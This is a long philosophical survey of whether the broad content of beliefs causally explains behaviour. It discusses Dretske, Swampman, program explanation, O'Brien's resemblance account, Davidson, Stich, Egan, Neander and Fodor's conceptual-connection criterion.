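Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that content does not explain the behaviour even in the rat's case. On Dretske's account, C represents the light only once it has the function of indicating the light, and it has this function only once learning has connected it to the movement, M. C therefore already causes M by the time it has any content, so its content cannot explain why it causes M. C causes M because it indicated the light during training, before it represented anything.

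Ludwig makes the same point by substituting Dretske's definition of representation into the explanation. Suppose we say that C causes M because C represents the light. By Dretske's definition, "C represents the light" means that C causes some bodily movement because it indicated the light. We are then explaining why C causes a movement by citing the fact that it causes one, without even specifying which.

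A defender of Dretske could reply that content at least points to the past indication that explains the behaviour. Similarly, calling a mark a scar tells us what kind of event produced it, even though its being a scar did not produce it. Ludwig finds this sort of reply implausible, and asks why we would bother with content if we could mention the past indication instead. The reply seems more plausible than Ludwig allows, since we can usually find out what people believe much more easily than how their brains came to be connected. But it shows at most that content is explanatorily relevant, and Dretske wanted it to be causally relevant.

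He might do better to appeal to what happens after the training. If the light stopped predicting food, the rat would eventually stop pressing the lever when it saw the light. So even after C has acquired a content, the connection between C and M depends partly on C's continuing to indicate something useful. But the rat keeps pressing because C still indicates the light, and it would keep pressing whether or not indicating the light had become C's function.

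### Behaviour that nobody learned

Ludwig's other main objection is that a belief can lead to almost any behaviour, depending on what else the person believes and wants. If you believe that somebody has insulted you, you may do nothing if you are timid, return the insult or hit him if you are quick-tempered, or start planning his downfall if you are patient. Learning cannot have connected your belief to all of these behaviours beforehand. If learning connected the belief to one movement because of what the belief indicated, this does not explain why the belief now causes a different movement.

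Oscar's belief that there is water in his glass normally leads him to drink. But if the tablecloth caught fire, the same belief would lead him to pour the water on it, even though he has never put out a fire. We would explain both actions by the content of his belief, with equal confidence.

Dretske could say that learning gives a brain state a more flexible role, so that it causes different movements when combined with different states. Ludwig doubts that rewards could do this. A reward strengthens whatever connection preceded it, and it is hard to see how it could prepare a state to combine sensibly with desires the animal did not have at the time. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related difficulty about long, coherent sequences of behaviour. A series of simple connections is enough to explain some of these, because each step puts the animal in a situation that prompts the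 next. But somebody who packs sandwiches for tomorrow's walk is not responding to a series of such prompts.

Unlearned behaviour is another problem for Dretske's account. Natural selection might take the place of learning, since ancestors whose internal states indicated the right things were more likely to survive. But selection seems to explain why most animals of a kind have a particular connection in their brains, rather than why this individual has it, whereas the rat's training changed that particular rat. The account is therefore most convincing for habits that an individual has acquired through rewards, which are only a small part of what we explain by people's reasons.

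### Swampman

Dretske's account also has a consequence that many philosophers find incredible. In a 1987 thought experiment by Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and reduces Davidson to ashes, and by coincidence an exact physical replica of him forms nearby. The replica, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would have. Davidson held that Swampman would have no thoughts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not really explain why, though he said that what a person's thoughts are about depends in the most basic cases on what has caused them.

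On Dretske's account, Swampman's brain states represent nothing because they have no functions. Nothing in his brain has ever indicated anything to him, or come to control a movement because it indicated something. So if he reaches for a glass, we cannot say that he does so because he believes there is water in it. Strict internalists have the opposite problem with the duplicate of Oscar in outer space, since they have to credit it with all of Oscar's beliefs.

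Ludwig gives a less fantastic version of the objection. If you became convinced that somebody had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining his behaviour by what he wants and believes, and this would seem even more natural if that person were you. Ludwig concludes that when we ask for people's reasons, we are not asking about their distant past.

Dretske replied with an example in which a whirlwind, by chance, assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his car. The duplicate has something that looks like a petrol gauge, but nobody put it there to indicate the level of petrol, so it doesn't represent the tank as full or empty, and it cannot be wrong. Dretske thinks we should say the same about Swampman's brain. The reply may persuade people who already accept that gauges and brains represent things in the same way. But most of us are more confident that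 we would still have beliefs if we turned out to be five minutes old than we are that the duplicate's gauge represents nothing.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends more fully the view that Swampman's thoughts have no real content. Most philosophers already accept that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, because he has never interacted with her. If the brain forms all its concepts the way it forms this one, by taking an imprint from things in the world, then Swampman lacks the others too. Similarly, a pattern in a piece of toast may look like the Virgin Mary without being a picture of her.

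On this account, Swampman finds his way to the kitchen because he still has an internal structure that matches Davidson's house. The match is accidental, as it would be if a hiker found a rock shaped like the house. For practical purposes, we can treat this match as a kind of content and say that he opens a door because he expects to see his mother behind it.

This makes it easier to accept that Swampman has no real content, but it weakens the case that real content explains behaviour. If the match between Swampman's brain and the house explains how he finds the kitchen, the same kind of match explains how Davidson finds it. Davidson's history then explains only how his brain came to match the house, which isn't what we usually want to know when we ask why somebody went to the kitchen.

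### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit, who also think that some content is narrow, require less of broad content than Dretske does. In articles from 1988 and 1990, they explained how a property can be explanatorily relevant without being efficacious. Their best-known example is a closed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. The flask cracks because a particular molecule hits the glass with enough momentum to break a bond in its surface. The boiling is not a further thing that hits the glass, but when water boils, so many molecules are moving fast that one or another is almost certain to break such a bond. We can therefore explain the crack by saying that the water boiled, because the boiling ensures that something with an efficacious property is there.

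Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that the machine will do certain things although electrical events in its circuits produce them. We also learn from such an explanation that the flask would probably have cracked even if the one molecule had missed, which we could not learn by following that molecule.

Broad content seems to fit this pattern. Anyone who believes that there is water in the glass must be in some internal state that, together with thirst, tends to produce reaching. If so, Oscar's belief ensures that he is in a state that can move his arm, although only the particular state he is in actually moves it. The explanation also covers people whose brains differ from his in detail.

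However, a property can easily ensure something in this sense without contributing to it. If the water boils on a Tuesday, its boiling on a Tuesday also ensures that some molecule will crack the flask, but the day contributes nothing. Oscar's past contact with H2O seems to contribute nothing either, since Twin Oscar has had no such contact and his belief ensures the movement equally well. The ensuring appears to depend only on what the two men share. Yablo faced much the same difficulty, and Jackson and Pettit could borrow his answer that we can pick out the right internal states only by what they are about. The relation to water, unlike the day of the week, would then contribute to the explanation.

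Even if broad content does ensure the movement, we probably wanted more than that when we said that Oscar reaches because of what he believes. By the same standard, the fact that a spot is a mosquito bite explains its swelling, although being a bite does not make anything swell. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien lists Jackson and Pettit among the philosophers who treat representational properties as relevant to explanation but causally inert.

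Their best answer is that most properties we mention in everyday causal explanations, such as the boiling of water or the fragility of glass, would also ensure effects rather than produce them. Even a brain state may only ensure that certain particles will push others in the right way. If we accept that the boiling of water caused a glass to crack, we should not expect more of beliefs. This seems right as a reply to someone who thinks that only the smallest particles cause anything. But the boiling consists of movements in the water itself, while Oscar's past contact with lakes is no part of what is now happening in his brain. The comparison therefore supports narrow content more clearly than broad content.

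Other philosophers would say that reasons never needed to be causes. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues that Dretske was misled by the English word "because". Dutch uses "doordat" for the thermostat that turns on the furnace because the temperature has dropped, and "aangezien" for the duke who stands up because the queen has come in, and the two words are not interchangeable. This shows that Dutch speakers distinguish reasons from other causes, but not that reasons aren't causes, since a language might well have a special word for causes that are also reasons.

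### Structural resemblance

O'Brien wants content to be a cause, and thinks Dretske chose the right sort of device but the wrong relation. Dretske's favourite example was a thermostat that turns on a furnace when the room gets cold. The temperature changes the thermostat's metal strip, but the strip's curvature also mirrors the temperature, because each temperature has its own degree of bend. O'Brien argues that this mirroring explains how the thermostat can control the furnace. The furnace would still come on at the right times if the curvature merely correlated with the temperature, but not if the temperature affected the strip without changing its shape.

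Certain bacteria provide a natural example. They need water without oxygen, and they contain magnetic particles that line up with magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere, following the particles takes them into deeper water, where there is less oxygen. The particles are useful because they point towards the right kind of water, even though magnetic north does not remove the oxygen and the lack of oxygen does not turn the particles.

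O'Brien requires only what he calls second-order resemblance. Two systems resemble each other in this way when we can pair members of one with members of the other, and relations in one with relations in the other, so that the pattern is the same. A brain state need not share properties with what it represents, so a thought about a tomato need not be red or round. Suppose that a strip has three curvatures, which go with 15, 18 and 21 degrees. Whenever one curvature is greater than another, the temperature that goes with it is lower. The curvatures therefore have the same pattern as the temperatures, although a curvature is nothing like a temperature.

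Resemblance has been unpopular as an account of representation. Nelson Goodman pointed out that a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the duke as much as the duke resembles the portrait, but the duke does not represent the portrait. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy equally well, but the photograph is still of Judy. Even more things share a pattern than look alike. The curvatures of the strip have the same pattern as the temperatures of the room and the prices of three bottles of wine.

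O'Brien answers that a representation needs a user as well as something to represent. A portrait represents the duke only because it makes people think of him. A brain state represents something by changing how a creature is disposed to behave towards that thing. The thermostat is disposed to respond to air temperature, so its strip represents air temperatures rather than wine prices. The resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents.

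Anne-Kathrin Koch, in *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, a commentary published with O'Brien's paper, objects that O'Brien no longer needs resemblance. He set out to explain how content can relate a person to the world and still depend on properties of the brain that move the body. A disposition to respond to certain things meets both demands, because it is a feature of the brain and, when something triggers it, the person acts on an object in the world. If that solves the problem, resemblance is only indirectly relevant to the solution.

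O'Brien replies in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux* that if a state's content consists in how it disposes a person to behave, the content cannot also explain why the person is disposed to behave that way. Something else about the state must account for the disposition, just as something about the *Mona Lisa* must account for its making people think of a dark-haired woman with a faint smile. The painting has this effect because it resembles such a woman, and O'Brien thinks resemblance also explains why brain states dispose people to behave as they do.

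The reply shows that O'Brien needs more than dispositions, but it also raises a difficulty for him. On his own account, dispositions settle whether the strip represents temperatures or prices, so that part of its content cannot explain them. The remaining part, the resemblance, does not seem to cause any movement either. If you bend the strip with your finger on a hot day, the circuit closes and the furnace comes on, although the curvature no longer matches the temperature. The curvature alone explains why the furnace comes on in this case, though the match explains why it usually comes on when the room is cold.

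O'Brien admits that he has discussed only a very simple device, and he leaves open whether the account extends to human thought. Even if it does, it may not show that broad content explains behaviour. The patterns in Oscar's brain are also in Twin Oscar's, and they match the behaviour of XYZ as well as they match that of H2O. If these patterns explain why Oscar reaches for his glass, they do so through something he shares with Twin Oscar.

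## Views on which content is not what causes behaviour

Davidson, Stich and Egan have each given up trying to explain how content could move Oscar's arm. Davidson thinks that Oscar's belief moves his arm, but that it makes no sense to ask which of the belief's properties made the arm move. Stich proposed that scientists should explain behaviour without mentioning content. Egan thinks that scientists need to mention content, but only to connect their theories with the questions they set out to answer.

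### One event under several descriptions

Davidson did more than anybody to persuade philosophers that reasons are causes. In 1963 he argued that a person's reasons explain an action only if they cause it. According to *Davidson on intentional causation* (Marras, 1999), this thesis won wide support. Suppose Oscar is fond of his aunt and also hopes to inherit her house. Either would be a good reason to visit her. If he goes only for the house, his fondness is a reason he has but not the reason he goes. Davidson thought the difference must be that his hope caused the visit and his fondness did not.

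To explain how reasons can be causes, Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), starts from three principles.

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. When one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law, which has no exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events.

The principles seem to conflict, because the first two appear to imply that strict laws cover some mental events. Davidson replies that events fall under laws only when described in certain ways. If Oscar's noticing the glass causes his arm to move, some strict law covers the two events. By the third principle, that law cannot be about noticings. The noticing must therefore also have a physical description, and Davidson counts any event with a physical description as a physical event. So Oscar's noticing the glass is identical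 to a particular physical event, presumably one in his brain. Philosophers call this token identity, because it concerns particular events and not kinds of event. When somebody else notices a glass, the event in her brain may be of a different kind.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody flips a light switch and unknowingly alerts a prowler in the bushes. For Davidson, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same event, so if one made the prowler run away, the other did too. But whether we have explained something depends on how we describe the events. The encyclopedia's *Anomalous Monism* points out that calling the cause of a bridge's collapse "the most newsworthy event of the day" may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone understand the collapse.

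### Sunburn

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson compares thoughts with sunburn to defend token identity against externalist objections. He makes the same point about his grandfather. We can describe a man as Davidson's grandfather only if Davidson exists, but that man could have lived and died without a grandson.

The comparison suggests that the event in Oscar's brain could have had a different content, just as the same damage to his skin could have come from a lamp. Surprisingly, Davidson seems to deny this. Burge's argument against token identity relies on the premise that a thought could not have had a different content and still been the same thought. Davidson accepts this premise and calls its denial absurd. Since he thinks the thought is the brain event, he must say that a brain event with a different history would have been a different event, however similar it was.

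Hyun Chul Kim (2008) reports in *Mental Causation, Intentional Action and Explanatory Practice* that Burge objects to this because such histories are irrelevant to the physiology of the brain. But physiologists are interested in kinds of event, so a physiologist who finds no difference between two brain events has not shown that they are one event, just as a metallurgist who finds no difference between two coins has not shown that they are one coin.

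Even if token identity survives, one can still ask which property of a state makes the difference to its effects. Skin burned by a lamp stings just as much as sunburned skin. Davidson coins the word "sunnishburn" for a condition just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. He uses it to discuss what a doctor can tell by looking, but it also seems natural to say that the skin stings because it is sunnishburned, and that the sun's involvement makes no difference. Narrow content would be the mental counterpart of sunnishburn. Davidson avoids that conclusion by rejecting the question of which property makes the difference.

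### Green pears on a scale

Davidson writes in *Thinking Causes* (1993), in a passage that Hyun Chul Kim quotes, that events, not our ways of describing them, have the power to change things. Oscar's belief moves his arm whether we call it a belief or a pattern of firing neurons. In Davidson's view, anyone who asks whether it does so as a belief or as a pattern of firing neurons has confused causing something with explaining it. Gibb, in *Why Davidson is not a Property Epiphenomenalist*, agrees that critics who accuse Davidson of giving mental properties no causal role usually overlook his theory of what causes are.

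But everyday examples support the critics. Ted Honderich imagines somebody putting green French pears on a scale. The pointer moves to the two-pound mark because of the pears' weight, not because they are green and French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience* replies that the colour is irrelevant only to this effect, since it may also catch a customer's eye. That is true, but it helps Honderich more than Davidson, because once we say which effect we mean, we can plainly say which property mattered.

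Brian McLaughlin found a gap in Davidson's reasoning. If one bag of pears weighs less than another, it does so however we describe the bags, but it still does so in virtue of its weight. Similarly, one event could cause another however we describe them and still do so in virtue of some of its properties. Someone who distrusts talk of properties can ask instead whether the scale's pointer would have stopped in the same place if the pears had been red, or if they had been lighter. We can ask the same sort of question about the content of Oscar's belief, so the original worry remains.

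Davidson thought that mental properties make a difference to what events cause, because they supervene on physical properties and physical differences affect what events cause. But supervenience is not enough to make a property causally relevant. If a greengrocer charges only by weight, two bags of pears cannot differ in price unless they differ in weight, yet the price has no effect on the scale's reading.

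The problem is worse for broad content. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts differ, so on Davidson's view something physical must differ too, but he accepted that this difference may lie outside the two men. It may be in the liquid that fills their lakes, which has no effect on how their arms move. Macdonald and Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, accept that mental events are physical events, but they think the problem about properties is real and that Davidson's supporters cannot avoid it.

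Davidson can still say that Oscar's hope caused the visit to his aunt and his fondness for her did not, so he keeps the distinction that led him to treat reasons as causes. But he cannot say that the hope led to the visit because it was a hope for the house. Neil Campbell thinks we should not expect this. On his view, reasons cause actions, but when we give somebody's reasons we are showing that the action was reasonable given what the person believed and wanted, not giving a causal explanation.

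The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an explanation by reasons can both make an action look reasonable and fit it under a generalisation, and that it would not satisfy us unless it did the second. This seems right. If people who wanted a house were no more likely than anyone else to visit its owner, we would not think that Oscar's hope of getting the house explained his visit, even if it made the visit look reasonable.

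### Swapping Oscar for a duplicate

Stich was more interested in how scientists should classify causes than in what causes are. In a 1978 article and in his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he defended what he called the replacement argument. Suppose somebody builds an exact duplicate of Oscar, kidnaps Oscar during the night and leaves the duplicate in his bed.

1. In the morning the duplicate gets up, drinks a glass of water and goes to work, as Oscar would have done. Nobody notices the swap, including the duplicate.
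2. Since the two would behave alike in any situation, a psychologist should explain their behaviour in the same way.
3. They have very different histories. Oscar learned the word "water" as a child, for example, and the duplicate has never learned anything.
4. The psychologist should therefore ignore a person's history, except for the traces it has left inside him.
5. The content of ordinary beliefs depends partly on history, so she should not explain behaviour by that content.

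Davidson's Swampman is in much the same position as this duplicate, and Davidson acknowledges that Stich had already used a very similar example.

The duplicate cannot do everything that Oscar could. If he signs the papers to sell Oscar's car, he has not sold it, because it is not his. Stich replied that a psychologist should set aside descriptions of behaviour that depend on facts such as who owns what.

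Even if that reply works, the argument shows only that a science of behaviour has no use for broad content. Fodor found similar considerations persuasive and concluded in 1987 that thoughts also have narrow content. As Davidson puts it, Fodor wanted to tinker with our ordinary notions of belief and desire, while Stich wanted a new science to replace them. Stich needed a further argument to rule out narrow content as well.

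### Mrs T and the assassination

Stich proposed that psychologists classify mental states by their syntax, or form. Two sentences can have the same form but be about different things, and Stich thought that brain states could too. Someone with a state of the form "if P then Q" and another of the form "P" will tend to acquire one of the form "Q", whatever the states are about.

Stich preferred syntax to content partly because we ascribe content so loosely. In his best-known example, Mrs T, an old woman with a failing memory, can still say that President McKinley was assassinated but no longer knows whether he is dead. We might say that she believes he was assassinated if we were testing which phrases she remembered, but not if we wanted to know what she understood. Stich thought that whether we should say so depends on how far she resembles us in the respects that matter to the conversation.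 A psychologist who classifies states by their form does not have to decide whether Mrs T has the belief, and can say instead that one of her states has survived while many of the states it used to interact with have gone.

But classifying mental states by syntax can also separate cases that belong together. Suppose three guests leave a hotel, one because he hears the alarm, another because she smells smoke, and the third because a porter shouts to him in Italian. They all believe that the hotel is on fire, which is why we expect them all to head for the stairs. We have no reason to think that their beliefs have the same syntactic form. If the forms differ, a psychologist who mentions only form will need three explanations, although the common-sense explanation, that they believe the hotel is on fire, covers all three guests.

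Stich also gives up more of common sense than Davidson does. If the true science of behaviour does not mention beliefs, we may be wrong to say that Oscar drank because he believed there was water in the glass. He might still have beliefs, just as ancient astronomers were looking at stars even though they were badly wrong about what stars are.

People would, however, lose some of their authority about themselves. Oscar can usually say what he believes without looking for evidence, but he cannot say what form his brain states have. Davidson doubts that Stich's psychology would leave anything for this authority to apply to. He says he can imagine a science of human behaviour without commonsense psychology but cannot think what would be interesting about it.

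### Content as a gloss

Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, agrees with Stich that ascriptions of content depend on context, and that computational psychologists classify states by their formal properties. Unlike him, she thinks content is useful to these psychologists because it depends on context.

Computational psychologists explain abilities such as vision by the calculations that parts of the brain perform. In Egan's example, adapted from Martin Davies, a part of one creature's visual system, the visex, uses the slight difference between the two eyes' images to compute how far away things are. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical part, the audex, which computes some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, both creatures would behave exactly as before. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are computationally the same device. She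 grants that specifying the mathematical function a device computes already interprets the device, but this interpretation is the same in all surroundings. There may well be real cases, since one device in early vision computes a function that smooths curves, and Egan thinks each of the other senses probably has a device that computes the same function.

Egan prefers to classify devices in this way because it yields more general explanations. A physicist who treats a falling leaf and the storm wind separately can also say how the leaf would fall on a calm day. Similarly, a psychologist who describes a device without mentioning its surroundings can say what it would do in different surroundings. Egan also appeals to David Marr's theory of vision, though other philosophers read that theory differently.

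Christopher Peacocke objected that psychologists who mention only formal states cannot explain how people come to be in states with content. Egan replies that psychologists also supply an interpretation, which pairs states of the device with things outside it, such as distances. We need the interpretation to understand why the device's calculations amount to seeing. Other interpretations are possible, since the same states might happen to rise and fall with the stock market, but they would not help explain vision.

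Most of our questions are about the world around us, so the interpretations that answer them usually assign broad content. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same computational state, but a psychologist could interpret Oscar's state as about water and Twin Oscar's as about XYZ.

In her later work, including the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan treats ascribing content as a practical matter and calls the interpretation a gloss. In a 2015 exchange with Karen Neander, she explained that a gloss helps scientists and students keep track of what a system is doing. They can choose it partly to suit their own purposes because it is not part of the theory proper.

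This view preserves more of common sense than Stich's does. We can still say that Oscar reached because he believed there was water in the glass, and doing so relates what happened in his brain to what we were curious about. But mentioning water does not identify what made him reach, since the same computational state would have moved his arm under any other gloss, or under none.

### What the toad sees

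In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander doubts that views of this kind are stable. She discusses toads, which hunt small things that move lengthways, as worms do. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire rapidly when it sees such a thing, even a strip of cardboard. These cells might represent food, in which case the toad is wrong about the cardboard, or something that moves like a worm, in which case it is right. A content pragmatist thinks the best answer depends on what we want to explain. Someone studying how toads survive may prefer the first answer, and someone studying their vision may prefer the second.

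Neander replies that these interests need not conflict. A biologist can explain how toads get enough to eat by pointing out that most things that move like worms are edible, without supposing that the toad represents them as food. If we also want to explain how the toad turns towards its target, we can add that the cells represent roughly where the target is, which is compatible with the other content of the toad's state.

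Neander's more serious objection is about the content of scientists' aims. According to pragmatists, whether a gloss is appropriate depends on what a scientist is aiming to explain. But an aim has content too, since aiming to explain vision is different from aiming to explain how geese fly. If the content of the aim is only a gloss, it seems to depend on somebody else's aims, and so on. If it is not a gloss, some content is real, and the pragmatist still has to explain it. Neander thinks that a pragmatist who leaves it unexplained looks a lot like a dualist.

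She also asks whether psychologists will always find content useful. If they won't, the pragmatist agrees with those who want to eliminate content from science and differs only about when to do so. If content will always be useful to them, their continued success with it is a good reason to think it is real.

Egan answers that she is describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not proposing a theory of what content is. She expects them to keep ascribing it as long as we see ourselves as creatures who solve problems and sometimes make mistakes. Neander responds that it is then unclear how much she and Egan disagree.

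But the answer also limits what Egan can tell us about Oscar. If her account covers only the states that scientists find inside people's heads, it leaves open what makes his belief a belief about water, and whether that content causes him to reach. If it also covers the beliefs and aims of whole people, it covers those of psychologists, and the content of a psychologist's aims would then play no more of a role in causing her to go to the laboratory than the content of Oscar's belief plays in causing his arm to move.

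## Whether a property that depends on the surroundings can do causal work

Stich and Egan set broad content aside because Oscar's arm would have moved in the same way without it. This assumes that only intrinsic properties are causally efficacious. But a rock orbiting a star moves in an ellipse, while an exact duplicate drifting through empty space does not. The two rocks are intrinsically identical, so the difference in their motion must come from their surroundings. Externalists can reasonably ask why the premise should hold for thoughts if it is false of rocks.

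### What locality supports

The two reasons for the premise, that causation is local and that duplicates in the same setting produce the same effects, support different conclusions.

In *Are There Really Social Causes?*, Faller quotes Ned Hall's precise version of the idea of locality. The breaking of a window and all its causes back to some earlier moment, such as the throw and the rock's flight, form a sequence. According to Hall, if an exact copy of this sequence occurs under the same laws, the copy of each cause is a cause of the copied breaking. This is plausible, but it concerns the whole sequence and not any one object in it. The rock's distance from the window is extrinsic to the rock but intrinsic to the sequence, so Hall's thesis allows the distance to matter causally.

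Locality also allows a thing's immediate surroundings to affect it. A cork rises when the surrounding water is denser than the cork. The water touches the cork, so nothing acts at a distance, but being surrounded by denser water is still an extrinsic property of the cork.

Some theories of causation are less permissive. Sydney Shoemaker holds that causal connections are manifestations of the intrinsic natures of properties, and Faller takes theories of this kind to require that causes be intrinsic. Anyone who already holds such a theory has a reason to accept the premise, but few externalists will already hold one.

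### What comparing duplicates supports

Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can’t Influence Behaviour*, turns the comparison of duplicates into a test. We hold a person's intrinsic properties fixed, vary the extrinsic ones, and ask whether behaviour would ever change. If it never would, the extrinsic properties have no causal power over behaviour. The test is attractive partly because it relies only on ordinary judgements about what people would do, not on physicalism or a guess about what an ideal science would look like.

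We also have to hold the setting fixed, as with the astronaut on the Moon. Gaukroger's toaster has the power to toast bread even if nobody has ever plugged it in. But being plugged in, which is an extrinsic property, is part of why toast came out this morning.

The test cannot show whether a thing's present setting does causal work, because it holds that setting fixed. It is a fair test of extrinsic properties that can vary while the setting stays the same, such as having a certain history. The standard examples look different depending on which of these kinds of property they involve.

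### Bites, coins, hearts and planets

The spot on Oscar's arm is a mosquito bite because of its history, but the chemicals under the skin make it swell. The mosquito injected those chemicals, so it is an earlier cause of the swelling, but this does not imply that the spot swells in virtue of being a bite.

Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, discusses a more serious example, the historical property of being a victim of the Hiroshima bombing. Many generalisations hold of the people who have this property, such as that they suffered from certain cancers. A defender of the premise can reply that the bomb damaged the cells of only some victims, and that these are the victims who get cancer. The damage is intrinsic, and doctors could in principle classify people by it instead. Wilson finds this plausible for the victims but denies that scientists could revise all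 their extrinsic categories in this way. Biologists, for example, classify animals into species partly by which populations breed with each other, so two physically identical animals could belong to different species.

Wilson seems right about classification. He also thinks that once we admit that scientists cite extrinsic kinds as causes, it is hard to deny that the extrinsic properties themselves are responsible for the effects. But doctors cite insect bites as causes too, and no one concludes from this that being a bite makes the skin swell.

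Fodor turns every particle in the universe into an H-particle by turning over his dime, but becoming an H-particle has no effects, so there are none to attribute to an internal correlate. Gaukroger points out that the story combines two arguments. The first applies her test, in which we change an extrinsic property and nothing else changes. The second is that there are infinitely many such properties, so anyone who accepts that one extrinsic property is efficacious must accept that they all are. Burge has challenged the second argument, and the cork shows why, since we can accept that the surrounding water matters without accepting that a distant coin does.

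An engineer could make the coin affect pebbles by building a machine that crushes one whenever the coin lands heads up. Then only pebbles made of H-particles would get crushed. But the machine would be reacting to the coin, and the pebble's being made of H-particles would not help cause the crushing.

Burge compares a heart with a physically identical organ whose function is to pump waste. If surgeons swapped them, each would do the other's job, so by Fodor's test they have the same causal powers. Burge replies that biologists identify an organ's powers relative to its normal environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this view it is reasonable to distinguish the two organs even if a swap would succeed. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, quotes Burge's complaint that Fodor in effect treats biology and psychology like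 physics.

This is a good reason to count the organs as different kinds of thing, but not to think that blood moves because the organ has the function of pumping blood. When the muscle contracts, it moves whatever fluid is in the chamber, and the organ's location determines which fluid that is. The organ's function may help to explain a different effect, such as why animals have an organ of this shape in their chests.

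The planet is the externalist's best case, since no internal difference explains why one rock moves in an ellipse and its duplicate does not. It is less obvious which extrinsic property is responsible. For Fodor, a planet is just a rock or something similar that revolves around a star, but the rock's path bends because a massive body is at a certain distance, not because the rock revolves. Being at that distance from such a body is also extrinsic, so the unqualified premise is false.

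A defender could try to save it by counting the star as a second cause and treating the rock and the star as a single system, whose properties are intrinsic to it. Faller proposes something similar for social properties. A dollar bill has its value because of what many people believe and do, so its value is extrinsic. Faller argues that if causes must be intrinsic, we should look for social causation at a higher level, often that of the whole society.

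This works well for the solar system because the star is pulling on the rock all the time. It works badly for Oscar because the system that includes everything relevant to the content of his belief would contain the lakes of his childhood, which are not acting on his arm when he reaches. Wilson distinguishes relations that affect what a thing can do at the time, such as a planet's relation to its star, from past events that affected it earlier, such as training. Oscar's contact with H2O is a past event of this second kind, and the traces it left in his brain are intrinsic.

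Not all broad content depends on the past, since Burge's patient has his belief about arthritis partly because of how doctors now use the word "arthritis". But the doctors don't act on his hand when he picks up the telephone, so his case is still more like that of the spot on Oscar's arm than that of a planet.

### Fodor's criterion

Fodor never denied that being a planet matters, since it affects a thing's path and so its causal powers. Wilson reports Stalnaker's objection that surroundings affect causal powers in many ways, and that Oscar's have certainly affected his brain. If affecting causal powers were enough, psychologists could justifiably classify thoughts by their broad content.

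Another difficulty was that Oscar keeps asking for water, and Twin Oscar for twin-water, wherever we put them. In "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991), Fodor admitted that this difference remains even if they swap places. He therefore needed a reason to disregard it that did not also apply to the difference between a planet and a drifting rock. His new argument, as presented by Baker (1994, in *Content and Context*) and Wilson, goes roughly as follows.

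1. Suppose that two causes have different properties, and that their effects have different properties too. The first difference is responsible for the second if each effect would have had the other's property had its cause had the other's property.
2. Even then, the difference between the causes is a difference in causal power, with respect to those effects, only if the connection is not a conceptual truth. In other words, it must not follow from our concepts alone that causes which differ in the one way have effects which differ in the other.
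3. Oscar has thoughts about water and Twin Oscar has thoughts about twin-water. This is responsible for the fact that Oscar drills for water while Twin Oscar drills for twin-water.
4. But it is a conceptual truth that thoughts which differ only in this way lead to behaviour which differs only in this way.
5. So the difference in broad content is not a difference in causal power with respect to that behaviour.
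6. Psychologists classify thoughts by their content, and scientists classify things by their causal powers. The content that psychologists need must therefore be narrow.

The second step is the criterion, which Fodor illustrates with families. If you have a sibling, any sons you have will be nephews, while an only child's sons will not be nephews on that side of the family. But nobody thinks that having a sibling gives you a real power to have sons who are nephews, because the connection follows from the meanings of the words alone.

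Being a planet passes the test. Kepler spent years working with astronomical observations to find out that planets move in ellipses, and he could not have learned this by thinking about the word "planet". Fodor makes the same point about meteors, which are rocks that collide with other rocks. It is a fact about the world that meteors leave craters.

The difference between Oscar's belief that water is wet and Twin Oscar's belief that twin-water is wet does not causally explain any difference in their behaviour. If each says what he believes, Oscar says that water is wet and Twin Oscar says that twin-water is wet, but this difference follows conceptually from the difference between their beliefs. If we describe their behaviour more neutrally, as making certain sounds, they behave in the same way, so there is no difference for the contents of their beliefs to explain.

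Stich noticed a loophole. Suppose that water is President Bush's favourite drink. Then Oscar's drilling has something to do with Bush's favourite drink and Twin Oscar's does not, and nobody could discover this by reflecting on concepts. Fodor closed the loophole by adding a second condition. If Oscar's thoughts are about water, then whatever is true of behaviour directed at water is bound to be true of his behaviour, including any connection with Bush. An effect guaranteed in this way does not count. By contrast, if thinking about topology gives you headaches, and headaches are painful, then thinking about topology leads to something painful, but this is not guaranteed, since topology might not have given you headaches.

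### Are conceptual connections a bar to causation?

According to the PhilArchive abstract of Fred Adams's *Reply to Russow* (1993), Adams considers Fodor's argument an unsuccessful attempt to revive the "Logical Connection Argument". In the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers used that argument to claim that reasons cannot cause actions, because wanting to do something is logically connected with doing it and causes must be logically independent of their effects. The usual answer, which Davidson gave in 1963, is that logical connections hold between descriptions. It is a conceptual truth that the cause of the fire caused the fire, yet something did cause it. Russow had objected that Adams concentrates on events when Fodor is concerned with properties, confuses the properties of causes with causal powers, and overlooks Fodor's aim of explaining only narrow behaviour. Adams denied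 all three charges.

Russow's point about properties has some force. Davidson's answer works for events because we can describe the same event in another way. It helps less with a property such as being soporific. That property is conceptually connected with sleep, and it seems causally idle when a pill sends somebody to sleep. So Fodor's criterion is partly right, although the conceptual connection may be a sign that a property is idle rather than the reason it is.

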